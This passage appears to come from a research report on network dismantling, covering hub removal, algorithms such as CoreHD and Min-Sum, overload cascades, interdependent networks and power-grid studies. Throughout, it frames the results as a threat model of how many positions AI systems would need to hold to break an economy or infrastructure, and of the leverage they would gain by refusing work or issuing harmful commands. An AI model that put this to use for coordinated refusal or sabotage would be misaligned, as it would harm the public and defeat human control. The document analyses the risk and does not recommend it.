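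Methods that generate networks at random would almost never produce such a design. When Doyle and colleagues repeatedly picked two links at random and swapped their ends, which leaves every degree unchanged, the engineered network quickly lost its performance, while the hub-centred one barely improved. Randomly sampling networks with a given list of degrees will therefore produce central hubs nearly every time, even though an engineer who has to pay for the cables will avoid them.

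The experiment has its own limits. Its designers built the engineered network to carry traffic and then judged it by how much traffic it carried. They also modelled each node as a single machine, but a hub made up of a building full of machines could handle far more. The experiment proves that a power law does not imply critical hubs, but four small networks are not enough to establish how often real hubs are harmless.

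### Routers and providers

Much of the dispute over the Internet's supposed weak point comes from confusing two kinds of map. On a *router-level* map, nodes are machines and links are physical connections. On a *provider-level* map, each node is a whole network run by one organisation, which may contain thousands of routers, and links are arrangements to exchange traffic. Albert's group tested targeted removal on a provider-level map, but others applied the result to routers. In *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, Alderson, Doyle and Willinger quote a popular account in which removing a few hubs left groups of "hopelessly isolated routers".

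They trace the mistake to a reversed inference. Preferential attachment produces both a power law and hubs that hold the network together. But other processes also produce power laws, so finding one doesn't prove that a network grew by preferential attachment or has critical hubs. Their article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and in it they defend their own earlier work. Still, the four networks with identical degrees are enough to show that a power law doesn't imply critical hubs.

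The engineering argument doesn't apply to providers. A single router has a fixed capacity, but a provider that gains customers can buy more routers, so it isn't forced to choose between many connections and fast ones in the same way. Provider-level maps also have some of the best statistical evidence for power laws. In Broido and Clauset's survey, about half of the maps from one long-running series reached the second-highest category, while the other half had only the weakest direct evidence. Wang's fit to one such map, with 26,475 nodes, gives an exponent of about 2.1, close to the range in which a few nodes can be decisive according to the theory.

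Doyle and colleagues therefore refute the claim that high-degree routers are the Internet's weak point, but not the claim that some providers are critical. Whether any provider is critical depends on how providers connect to one another, which backup arrangements they have and how many of their links the maps miss. Removing a provider from the map also simulates all its machines ceasing to exchange traffic at once, which one router's failure would not normally cause.

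It is also unclear how far the router example extends to other systems. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) compares networks from four scientific fields with *configuration-model* graphs, which have the same degrees as the real networks but random links. These graphs closely reproduced how average path length, clustering and other properties change with network size, including the tendency of well-connected nodes to link to each other, which is closely related to S. Random wiring may therefore be a reasonable first guess for a network that nobody has designed as a whole, and an economy's supply relationships fit that description better than a telephone company's cables do. But a good match to averages across many networks can hide large differences at the few nodes that matter, and none of these properties measures what happens after a hub fails.

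### A test for a claimed hub

A proposed critical hub should be tested by removing it, letting the rest of the network adjust, and measuring how much service people still receive. The adjustment has to reflect real capacities, because almost any busy node will look critical if traffic can't reroute at all, and almost none will if spare routes can carry unlimited traffic. Repeating the measurement for other nodes then shows whether the hub is special or the whole network is fragile.

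The removal test covers only one way of causing harm. Doyle and colleagues distinguish components that "fail off", meaning they stop working, from components that "fail on", meaning they keep running but misbehave. The Internet's rules for exchanging data let it work around missing machines, but worms, spam and hijacked computers exploit those same rules. A node that nobody would miss can still do damage while it is connected. The test therefore measures the leverage a node's holder could gain by refusing to act, but puts no upper limit on what the holder could achieve by acting.

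## How few nodes break a network, and which measures find them

The attacks in the earlier sections removed the best-connected nodes first, but a different choice of nodes might break a network with far fewer removals. If so, the thresholds given so far overstate how many positions an AI system would need. Physicists call the search for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network *network dismantling* or *optimal percolation*.

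The problem has an exact form. Given a network of *N* nodes and a target share θ (theta), find the smallest set of nodes *S* such that

size of the largest component after removing S ≤ θ × N

With a target of 10%, a network of a million firms counts as dismantled once no connected group contains more than 100,000 of them. The target is a convention, and *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024) reports no agreement on which of the common choices, 1%, 10%, 18% and 80%, marks a system's failure. The usual version of the dismantling problem also counts every removal equally, whether the node is a market stall or a multinational.

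### Why the exact answer is out of reach

A computer can quickly check whether removing a given set of nodes breaks a network by deleting them and measuring what is left. Finding the smallest set that breaks it is much harder. Artime and colleagues point out that a network of just 50 nodes has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible sets. At a million checks per second, trying them all would take about 36 years, and each extra node in the network doubles the time.

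A cleverer search might skip most of those sets, but Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) proved in *Network dismantling* that the problem is *NP-hard*. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof uses *vertex cover*, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link, which was already known to be hard. Suppose a fast method could cut any network into pieces of at most three nodes by removing as few nodes as possible. To find a vertex cover with it, one could attach an extra node to every node in the network, then run the method. If two linked nodes both remained with their extra nodes, they would form a piece of four, so the method must remove at least one node from every such group. Any extra node it removes can be swapped for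 the original node it was attached to, and the resulting set touches every original link. Conversely, removing a vertex cover leaves each remaining original node connected only to its own extra node. A fast way to dismantle networks would therefore also solve vertex cover.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and approximate methods can do very well on typical cases. For a homogeneous network with a mean degree of 3.5, Braunstein and colleagues calculated that the smallest dismantling set contains about 17.5% of the nodes, and their method found one with 17.8%. There is no comparable estimate of the minimum for real networks, so the best published set gives only an upper limit, which later work may lower.

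### Four rankings and a bridge

The simplest way to choose which nodes to remove is to rank them and start from the top. Two common rankings use degree and betweenness. When several shortest paths connect the same two nodes, each path counts as an equal fraction in calculating betweenness.

A node's *PageRank*, a measure Google's founders devised for web pages, is the share of time a walker would spend there if she followed links at random and occasionally jumped to a random node. The *k-core* of a network is what remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than *k* links. A node's *core number* is the largest *k* for which it is in the *k*-core, so nodes deep inside a tightly knit group have high core numbers.

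These measures can disagree completely. Imagine two groups of ten nodes, where each node is linked to every other node in its group. One more node connects the two groups by linking to three members of each. The table gives the scores for each kind of node, using a 15% chance of a jump at each step for PageRank.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Core number | Largest component once the node is gone |
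|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining node | 6 | 100 | 3.3% | 6 | 10 |
| Each of the six members linked to it | 10 | 25.7 | 5.2% | 9 | 20 |
| Each of the other fourteen members | 9 | 0 | 4.7% | 9 | 20 |

Ten members on one side and ten on the other make 100 cross-group pairs, and every path between them passes through the joining node. Removing it cuts the largest component from 21 nodes to 10, while removing any other node leaves 20. Only betweenness ranks the joining node first, while degree, PageRank and core number all rank it last.

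Even a perfect ranking of single nodes would not solve the problem. If a second joining node had links to the same six members, removing either joining node would leave the other 21 nodes connected, so a test of one removal at a time would rate both as harmless. Removing both would leave two separate groups of ten. Testing single removals can also overstate the combined damage from a pair. In the town of twelve firms, removing the bank or the haulier alone did great damage, but their effects partly overlapped.

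### Updating the ranking

One partial remedy is to recalculate the scores after every removal. *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (Holme, Kim and colleagues, 2002) compared fixed and recalculated rankings, each based on either degree or betweenness. It tested all four combinations on two real networks (2,010 physicists who had written papers together and 2,210 Internet providers) and on four kinds of artificial network.

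Removing the top-ranked nodes usually did more damage when the rankings were recalculated along the way, because removals change which nodes matter. On the provider network, removal by degree and removal by betweenness did almost equal damage, since the providers with the most links also lay on the most shortest paths. Removal by betweenness did more damage to the physicists' network, while removal by degree did more damage to homogeneous networks.

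In the scale-free model, betweenness was more effective than degree when the rankings were recalculated as nodes were removed, but less effective when they were fixed. Holme and colleagues explain that removing a node changes only its neighbours' degrees but can redirect shortest paths anywhere in the network, so a betweenness ranking goes out of date faster.

Recalculation did not always help. In a *small-world* network, a ring of nodes linked to their neighbours with a few long-distance shortcuts, removing nodes by recalculated degree did the least damage of the four strategies once about a quarter of the nodes were gone. Nearly all the nodes have similar degrees, so the one with the most links has no special role.

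Efficient removal also requires computing time. Ranking the nodes by betweenness once takes a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of links, or about five trillion for a million nodes and five million links. The recalculated version repeats this work after every removal.

*Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* (2013) again found betweenness the most effective ranking on real networks, except on an email network attacked using a fixed ranking. The study treats a fixed ranking as equivalent to removing all the nodes at once, as in a vaccination campaign. But someone with a complete map could also use a recalculated ranking this way, by deleting nodes from a copy of the map, updating the scores as they go, and then removing all the listed nodes from the real network at once.

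### Scoring a node by its surroundings

Degree takes account only of a node's own links, and betweenness requires the whole map. *Collective influence*, which Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, introduced, lies between the two. The score of node *i* is

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) × sum of (k_j − 1) over all nodes j exactly ℓ steps away

where *k* is a node's degree and ℓ is a distance that the user chooses. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, recalculates and repeats.

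The formula comes from a refined version of the condition for random failure, which depends on how many new routes each step along a link opens. Morone and Makse calculated this growth rate from a particular network's actual links and looked for the fewest removals that would reduce it to one. The score approximates that search.

The ranking depends on the distance used in the formula. In the example with one joining node, a distance of one gives that node a score of 270, the members linked to it 711 and the rest 600, so the joining node still ranks last. With a distance of two, the scores are 560, 243 and 40 respectively, and the joining node ranks first. The formula has to include nodes beyond the joining node's neighbours to reflect how much of the network lies behind them.

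Morone and Makse described a "weak-node effect", in which nodes with few links are among the most influential. Braunstein and colleagues tested how much such nodes matter in a homogeneous network with a mean degree of six. A typical set of nodes that their method chose to remove included about 460 with four links or fewer. When they barred the method from using any of these, the set it found was only about 50 nodes, or 0.2%, larger. Weakly connected nodes are therefore easy to replace in random networks, but those networks rarely contain a bridge between two dense groups. In the example of the two groups, removing the joining node is enough to leave no component larger than ten nodes. If that node were ruled out, four removals would be needed.

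Much of this work calls the nodes whose removal breaks a network "influencers", which can suggest that they are also good at spreading things. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) explains that finding these nodes and finding the best spreaders are the same problem in one model of spreading, where a person adopts something only when all but one of their contacts have done so. Artime and colleagues note that the two problems generally differ in other models. An AI system that is well placed to spread a message may therefore be in a poor position to stop one.

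### Breaking the loops

Better methods came from observing that a network without loops is easy to break up. Braunstein and colleagues cite a proof that removing at most one in every *C* + 1 nodes is enough to divide any loop-free network into pieces of no more than *C* nodes. For a loop-free network of a million nodes, 999 removals are therefore enough to leave pieces of 1,000 nodes or fewer. Most of the removals in a real network are needed to destroy the loops, which provide the alternative routes that keep it connected.

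Their method, *Min-Sum*, has three stages. The first looks for a small set of nodes whose removal leaves no loops. It repeatedly estimates how many removals each part of the network would need, depending on what happens to the neighboring node, and passes these estimates along the links until they stop changing. The second stage breaks up any large loop-free pieces that remain. The third puts back nodes that didn't need to be removed, because real networks have many short loops that can remain if they lie inside a small piece. On a sample of the Twitter network with 532,000 accounts, this last stage reduced the number of removals by 20%.

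*Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks* (Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou, 2016) proposed a simpler algorithm, *CoreHD*, that does nearly as well. It first reduces the network to its 2-core by deleting nodes with a single link until none remain. It then removes the node with the most links within that core, updates the core and repeats until the core is empty. Finally, it cuts the remaining pieces and, like Min-Sum, puts back nodes that didn't need to be removed.

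The town of twelve firms shows why the core matters. Suppose the haulier also traded with one firm in a much larger economy with many loops. Repeatedly stripping away firms with only one link would remove the shops and farms, then the bank and the wholesaler, and finally the haulier. CoreHD would therefore not remove the bank, although it has seven links. The bank could still cut off its six shops, but the rest of the economy would stay connected.

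Zdeborová and colleagues compared several methods for breaking a homogeneous network of 50,000 nodes, with a mean degree of 3.5, into components that each contain no more than 1% of the nodes. The first row of the table comes from the earlier rule by Dorogovtsev and Mendes, not from this experiment.

| Method | Share of nodes removed |
|---|---|
| Degree, fixed ranking (from the rule) | about 31% |
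| Degree, recalculated | 22.3% |
| Collective influence | 20.1% |
| CoreHD | 18.5% |
| Belief propagation, a method similar to Min-Sum | 17.8% |
| Theoretical minimum | 17.5% |

The targeted thresholds in the earlier sections therefore overestimate the minimum number of nodes an attacker would need. For this network, choosing nodes well reduces the number by more than 40%. But the theoretical minimum is only slightly lower, so even the best possible choice would require close to 17.5% of the nodes, not just a handful.

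Loop-breaking methods can also be used to test whether good sets consist of individually important nodes. Braunstein and colleagues ran Min-Sum 1,000 times on a homogeneous network of 78,125 nodes with the same mean degree, breaking ties differently each time. The resulting sets were within 40 nodes of one another in size, but two typical sets shared only 82% of their members. A new set built from the nodes that appeared most often had to contain 20.1% of the network instead of 17.8%, or about 1,800 more nodes. Many different sets are almost equally good, but combining the nodes they most often include produces a worse set because the effects of those nodes overlap.

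### Thirty methods on 185 networks

More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning systems to choose which nodes to remove. *FINDER*, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned by trial and error on small computer-generated networks and was then used on new ones. Another system, *GDM*, learned from small networks for which its designers had found the best set of nodes by trying every combination.

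*NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 older methods and 12 learned ones on 184 real networks and one artificial reference network, ranging from 14 to about 1.69 million nodes. Each method removed nodes with the aim of leaving a largest component of at most 10% of the network. For a selection of the methods, the table shows the median share of nodes removed and the number of networks finished.

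| Method | Median share removed | Networks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Core number | 27.2% | 100% |
| Betweenness, fixed | 23.4% | 87% |
| Degree, fixed | 20.0% | 100% |
| PageRank, fixed | 17.5% | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | 16.1% | 100% |
| FINDER | 15.3% | 100% |
| Collective influence | 13.7% | 95% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | 10.3% | 67% |

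As Holme and colleagues would have expected, betweenness is worse than degree at finding the nodes that break a network when the ranking is fixed, but better when it is recalculated as nodes are removed. Core number is the worst of the informed rankings, probably because it favours nodes in dense groups, where the neighbours have plenty of other routes.

The medians include only completed runs, which makes methods that fail on difficult networks look better than they are. Recalculated betweenness did not finish on any network with more than 100,000 nodes, so its 10.3% is not directly comparable with CoreHD's 10.7%. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on every network and counted a failure as last place, belief propagation, CoreHD and Min-Sum ranked highest. CoreHD typically took less than two seconds.

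The learned methods did not consistently improve on the older ones. Their lowest median, 11.4%, came from a system that finished 91% of the networks and included a final stage that put unnecessary nodes back. Without that stage, its median was 19.5%, barely better than removing nodes in a fixed order of degree. The same stage lowered GDM's median from 16.1% to 12.2%. Much of the learned methods' success therefore came from a step that Min-Sum and CoreHD also use. A method in which a language model wrote and revised the scoring formulas also reached 19.5%, but it took a median of 78 minutes and finished 55% of the networks. Changjun Fan, the lead designer of FINDER, co-wrote the benchmark, so there is no obvious reason it would understate what learning can do.

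Machine learning did better in Artime and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods, where GDM with the clean-up stage had the best average score. They added up the size of the largest component over the whole sequence of removals, instead of counting the removals needed to reach the target. GDM's three designers also co-wrote the review. No method was best everywhere in this comparison either. Recalculated degree scored only 14% worse than the best method on biological networks, on average, but more than five times worse on technological ones. On one road network, which has no hubs to target, it scored about 22 times worse.

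The difference between the two measures matters to anyone who holds only part of a set. Removing the nodes in one of the smallest sets tends to do little damage until nearly all of them are gone. For CoreHD, the largest single drop in the benchmark typically came after 9.6% of the network's nodes had been removed, when one more removal split off a group equal to 18% of the network. An AI system with half the positions in a minimal set may have much less than half the full set's effect. Methods such as *explosive immunization*, which works backwards by adding nodes in an order that keeps the pieces small for as long as possible, do more damage earlier but need slightly more removals in total.

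### From shares to numbers of positions

The best methods that work on networks of every size need to remove about one node in ten to break a network. In an economy of a million firms, CoreHD's median share would be 107,000 positions. A developer that sold its system without considering where its customers sat in the network would need closer to 773,000, the figure for random removal.

The median is only a rough guide because these networks differ so much, and some break after far fewer removals. Zdeborová and colleagues found such networks using CoreHD and a stricter target, which allowed no component to contain more than 1% of the nodes.

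| Network | Nodes | Nodes removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 265,214 | 1,070 | 0.4% |
| Roads | 1,379,917 | 20,289 | 1.5% |
| Internet, smaller map | 6,474 | 156 | 2.4% |
| Internet, larger map | 1,696,415 | 73,601 | 4.3% |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 327 | 6.6% |
| Scientific co-authors | 23,133 | 2,600 | 11.2% |
| Online friendships | 196,591 | 27,148 | 13.8% |
| Citations between papers | 34,546 | 13,523 | 39.1% |

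The number of links explains part of the spread. The citation network has an average degree of 24 and so many alternative routes that more than a third of its papers must be removed to break it. The email and road networks both have an average degree below three. The email network has few independent loops, and removing 1,189 nodes destroys them all, while the road network needs almost 244,000 removals.

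Roads break easily for a reason unrelated to hubs. Removing the junctions along the borders between regions is enough to divide the map. On a square street grid of the same size, blocks of 117 by 117 junctions would each contain about 1% of the network, and clearing one row and one column per block would remove about 1.7% of the junctions, which is close to CoreHD's result on the real roads. A network without hubs can therefore break after losing a smaller share of its nodes than most heavy-tailed networks, though the border still contains about 20,000 junctions.

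Large networks in these studies often break when well under 10% of their nodes are removed, but that is still a large number of nodes. Braunstein and colleagues dismantled their Twitter sample by removing 3.4% of the accounts, about 18,000, and a YouTube network of 1.13 million accounts by removing 4.0%, about 45,000. As in the original experiment by Albert's group, larger networks did not break at a smaller share. In homogeneous networks of up to 100 million nodes, the share needed to reduce the largest component to a given size stayed the same.

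Better algorithms could still lower the figures for real networks. Collective influence had to remove 5.6% of the Twitter accounts, and on the email network it removed 21,465 nodes, about 20 times as many as the 1,070 CoreHD removed. But since 2016 the leading methods have found sets of similar size on most networks, and of the large networks here, only the email network comes close to breaking with fewer than a thousand removals.

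It is uncertain how well these figures apply to an economy. Only six of the networks in the benchmark are economic or financial, and Yang and colleagues left out networks whose meaning depends on the direction or strength of their links, such as dependence networks. The size of the network also matters as much as the share of nodes removed. Artime and colleagues describe a network of 309 people involved in corruption that fell apart after about 20 were removed. An industry with a few hundred firms might likewise break after a few dozen removals, even if an entire economy would take thousands.

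## When staying connected is not the same as working

The counts in the previous section, such as 327 removals to break a power grid of 4,941 nodes, come from deleting nodes and checking which of the others can still reach one another. Artime and colleagues point out that this method assumes a system can do its job only if it stays connected as a whole. Many systems don't fit this assumption. Suppose a grid serves 100 towns in four regions of 25, and each region has a power station that can meet its needs. If the lines between the regions fail, the largest component drops from 100 towns to 25, but nobody loses power. Or suppose three bridges lead into a city and two of them close. Every street can still reach every other street, but most of the morning traffic can't get in.

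In *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, Crucitti, Latora and colleagues propose a graded measure of how well a damaged network works, called *global efficiency*. It is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of one divided by the number of links on the shortest route between them, with pairs that have no route counted as zero. They compare two networks of five nodes. The first is connected, with seven links and an average path length of 1.3. The second has three nodes that all link to one another and two that link to nothing. The average path length within its largest component is 1, which makes the broken network look better. Global efficiency correctly ranks the connected network higher, at 0.85 against 0.3. But it doesn't account for limits on how much traffic each route can carry, so closing the bridges would barely lower it.

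### Overloads that spread

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, added capacity to the picture. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each step along the shortest path, so a node's load is its betweenness. Each node can carry somewhat more than its normal load:

capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

The *tolerance* α (alpha) is the same for every node. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. This repeats until no remaining node is overloaded.

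For example, a node with a normal load of 100 and a tolerance of 0.2 has a capacity of 120. If a failure elsewhere sends it 15 more units, it copes. If it receives 30 more, its load is 130, it fails, and those 130 units need another route. Suppose five similar nodes share them equally. Each then carries 126 units and fails as well, which leaves 630 units looking for a route. Seven similar nodes would have carried about 119 each, and the cascade would have stopped. (In the full model, the total load also changes, because detours are longer and failed nodes stop sending traffic.)

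Motter and Lai removed a single node with one of the highest loads from several networks.

| Network | Nodes | Tolerance | Effect of removing one high-load node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model, mean degree about 2 | about 5,000 | 0.2 | More than 60% of nodes affected |
| The same model | about 5,000 | 1 | Largest component shrinks by more than 20% |
| Homogeneous, three links per node | 5,000 | 0.05 | No cascade |
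| Internet, provider-level map | 6,474 | up to 0.4 | More than 20% of nodes disconnected |
| Western US power grid | 4,941 | 1 | Largest component shrinks by more than half |

CoreHD needed 156 removals to break an Internet map and 327 to break a power grid, and those networks had the same numbers of nodes as these. Its target was stricter, but the difference is still large. If overloads spread as they do in this model, one position could be enough to cause damage that otherwise takes dozens or hundreds.

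But the position has to have a high load. Random failures of single nodes rarely started a large cascade in any of these networks. On the power grid, removing one of the best-connected nodes didn't start a large cascade either, because the grid's nodes have fairly similar numbers of connections but uneven loads.

The model leaves out much of what keeps real networks running. It assumes that every pair of nodes exchanges the same amount of traffic and that operators never cut demand to save an overloaded node. It also sends traffic along shortest paths, whereas electricity divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties. Some features do carry over. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) reports a latent period before the collapse both in Motter and Lai's model and in a more realistic power-flow model, and such a delay could give operators time to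 act. In *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), a simulated cascade on the British high-voltage grid began with one failed line and was strongly *nonlocal*, meaning that later failures occurred far from earlier ones. Knowing only a node's surroundings is therefore not enough to predict what its loss would do.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mutual dependence with two networks of equal size. Each node in one network and its single partner in the other depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

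Suppose two homogeneous networks each have a mean degree of four, and each node works only if its partner in the other network works. If 40% of the first network's nodes are removed at random, their partners stop too, leaving 60% of the nodes in each network. The removals also cut some of the first network's remaining nodes off from its giant component, so only 53% of its nodes still work. The partners of these newly lost nodes stop, the second network fragments further, and only 43% of its nodes still work. This reduces the first network to 39%, and then the second to 36%. The losses get smaller for a while, but they continue until neither network has a giant component.

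The next table, calculated from Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, compares the coupled pair with a single network.

| Nodes removed at random | Share of all nodes still working, one network | Share still working, each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0 |
| 60% | 26% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

Two such networks with the same mean degree collapse when the fraction of nodes surviving the initial random loss falls to 2.4554 divided by the mean degree. (The paper's abstract gives the constant as 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.) With a mean degree of four, that fraction is 61%, so the pair collapses after a random loss of about 39%, while a single network lasts until the loss reaches 75%. A single network's giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing, but the coupled pair still has about 31% of its nodes working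 just before the threshold and none just after it, so monitoring the size of the working part would give little warning.

Coupling also reverses the earlier result that heavy-tailed degrees protect a network against random failure. Buldyrev and colleagues compared coupled networks with a mean degree of four and found that a smaller random loss destroys the pair when the range of degrees is broader. One reason is that partners are matched at random, so a hub with hundreds of links may depend on a node with one link and fail when that link is lost. Another is that, for a fixed average, a network with a few very large hubs has many more nodes with few links, which are the easiest to cut off.

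In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later relaxed the assumption that every node needs a partner, letting only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. If the second network depends entirely on the first, but fewer than about 21% of the first network's nodes depend on the second, the collapse becomes gradual. At that 21% boundary, their formulas give a threshold of about 54% instead of 39% for a mean degree of four, and the first network still has about a fifth of its nodes working when the second has none.

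This reassurance depends on the shape of the networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied two coupled square grids, which resemble a map more closely than random links do, and found that any amount of coupling makes the collapse abrupt. Complete coupling lowers the breakdown threshold from about 41% to 17%. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review, describes experiments with coupled superconducting systems that confirmed the predicted abrupt transition. These experiments show that the mathematics can describe a physical system, but they provide little evidence on whether power grids and their control systems depend on each other in this way.

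Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested that and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and attached a communication network to a varying share of them. In their simulations, the communication network reported overloaded lines to a control centre, which then cut supply or demand at chosen places before more lines failed. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and measured how much of the original demand the grid still met.

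Korkali and colleagues tried three kinds of coupling between a power grid and its communication network. In the first, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept working through a blackout. In the second, equipment was more likely to fail the more power its location had lost. In both, the grid met more demand as coupling increased. Coupling did harm only in the third, where losing communication at a location immediately shut down the generators and consumers there. They consider this case unrealistic, since engineers design control systems to prevent it. The older model found coupling harmful because it included the ways trouble spreads between networks but none of the ways one network protects the other.

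The difference affects what the operator of a control system could achieve by refusing to work. In the first two designs, if the control system stops, the grid is no worse off than a grid without such controls, and nothing happens until the next emergency. In the third, the refusal itself causes the blackout. Similarly, an AI system that helps a firm through unusual events probably has less immediate leverage than one the firm can't operate without for even an hour, even if both have the same links on a map. An AI system that issues harmful commands could do damage in any of the three designs, but the simulations didn't test this.

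### Maps tested against power flows

Physicists often study grids using only their maps, because data on electrical loads are harder to get. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) measured how much accuracy this shortcut loses in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They simulated a standard test grid and 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States and Canada, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. In each area they removed up to ten nodes, chosen at random, by degree, by betweenness, or by how much power normally passed through them.

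They then compared three measures of damage. The first two were the average path length and *connectivity loss*, which is the share of power stations that an average node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout, measured as the demand that remained unmet. To find it, they calculated how the power would flow after each failure, disconnected overloaded lines, balanced supply and demand in any part of the grid that had split off, and repeated this until nothing was overloaded.

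The maps were broadly right, since targeted removals did more harm on average than random ones by all three measures. But the most harmful strategy depended on the measure. Removing the nodes with the highest betweenness did the most harm to path length, removing those with the highest degree caused the most connectivity loss, and removing those that carried the most power did the most harm in the flow model.

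The maps predicted blackout size poorly in individual simulations. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48 overall, so one measure accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. Among removals by betweenness, the correlation was 0.14, which is almost no relationship. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the power stations caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues found that connectivity loss roughly predicts the smallest blackout that could follow, but the blackout could be almost any size above that minimum.

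The same simulations give some of the strongest support so far for the idea that a few positions are enough. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, against 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. Ten nodes are 0.7% to 3% of an area, well below the 6.6% that CoreHD had to remove to break the western grid. However, Hines and colleagues appear to have simulated each area without help from its neighbours, and the model's automatic rules may respond less well than trained operators. An attacker would also need to know how much power passes through each node, which a map of the lines does not show.

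In later tests, network maps predicted the effects of failures little better, even with improved centrality measures. Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, weighted the links by their electrical properties before calculating how much losing each line would change the nodes' centrality. On one small test grid with 39 nodes, the resulting rankings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the strain that each loss would put on the remaining lines. In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026), a study mainly about finding faults in computer networks, betweenness was somewhat better at identifying which power lines would join a cascade. Given one line that joined and one that did not, it ranked the right one higher between 59% and 71% of the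 time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was a poor predictor of how much demand for power would go unmet, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.29.

A map can help show whether one network design is sturdier than another, even if it can't identify the node whose loss would cause a blackout. When Korkali and colleagues simulated random failures in five types of network, a simple model of spreading failure and a power-flow model ranked their robustness in nearly the same order. In both models, the scale-free network was the most robust, and the square lattice and the real power grid were the most fragile.

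### The few lines that keep failing

Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) ran one of the largest tests of this kind in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*. They modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, with more than 100,000 transmission lines, under 46 sets of conditions covering different years, seasons and levels of demand. In each simulation, they removed three lines at random from one part of the grid and followed the cascade. They separated *primary failures*, in which a line overheated and went out of service, from *secondary failures*, in which an intact line lost power because others had failed.

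Only 10.8% of the connections in the network ever had a primary failure, and about 2% of all connections accounted for about 85% of these failures. Under any one set of conditions, well under 1% of the lines were vulnerable.

The vulnerable lines are the ones that fail during a cascade, not the ones whose removal starts it. Large cascades were more likely when the first failures occurred close to the vulnerable lines and to one another, but the small number of vulnerable lines doesn't prove that a small set of nodes controls the grid.

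The set of vulnerable lines also changes with conditions, and few lines were vulnerable under all of them. The average size of a cascade varied between conditions by a factor of 10 to 100. The same three failures could cause a major blackout on one day and have no effect on another. Someone who wanted to use a position in the grid would have to know the grid's current state as well as its layout, and a threat that was credible on a hot afternoon might not be by the evening.

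Network structure did explain part of the pattern. Connections with a core number of one, which lie on branches with no alternative routes, almost never had a primary failure. Between 7% and 19% of those with higher core numbers did. The many alternative routes in a network's core made core number a poor guide to which nodes to remove. They make it useful here because a line with many parallel routes is more likely to receive diverted power when one of them fails.

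Lines also tend to fail together. In a companion paper, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), the same researchers found structured and often surprisingly large groups of components whose failures were correlated. Adding up each line's separate risk would therefore misjudge the chance of a very large blackout.

### How long the damage lasts

None of these models includes repairs. Motter and Lai remove failed nodes permanently because they assume that a cascade happens much faster than the network can grow. The power-flow simulations end when no line is overloaded, which is when operators would begin restoring the grid. A breakdown threshold therefore gives the size of a failure, but not whether it lasts an hour or a month.

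A cascade can also spread across a whole region and leave relatively little to repair. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, secondary failures were 3.77 times as common as primary ones, so about 79% of the failures were on intact lines that had only lost their supply. These lines would work again without repair once power returned to the lines around them. Even a primary failure need not involve physical damage, because protective equipment can disconnect a line before it breaks. Restarting a grid safely still takes time, however.

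Repair also changes the number of positions an attacker needs, because the attacker has to keep disabling nodes as they are restored. Suppose an attacker wants to keep the 327 nodes from the dismantling example disabled, and crews restore each one after an average of two days. The attacker then has to disable about 164 nodes every day. If repairs take two weeks, about 23 a day are enough. Artime and colleagues describe repairs and adaptive responses as the best remaining defence once a collapse is under way, and note that some networks can also recover spontaneously.

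When an AI system refuses to do its work, its node stays out of action until people replace the system or do the job by hand, so the system doesn't have to disable the node again. The repair time is however long the replacement or the return to manual work takes. A company that can return to manual control in an hour loses an hour of service, however central its position, while one that has dismissed the staff who knew the work might need months. If the systems in a dismantling set refuse one after another, people may replace the first before the last one stops, in which case the network never reaches its threshold.

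## Targeting with an incomplete map

In the earlier sections, whoever chose the targets had a complete map of the network or a list of every node's degree. Nobody has such a map of an economy. A map of the town of twelve firms might leave out the haulier (a missing node), leave out its business with the wholesaler (a missing link) or show a contract that ended last year (a false link). If there is no map, an outsider may have only a noisy ranking of firms, such as a list by number of staff, and an insider may see only the firms its employer deals with. Some of these kinds of ignorance weaken an attack much more than others.

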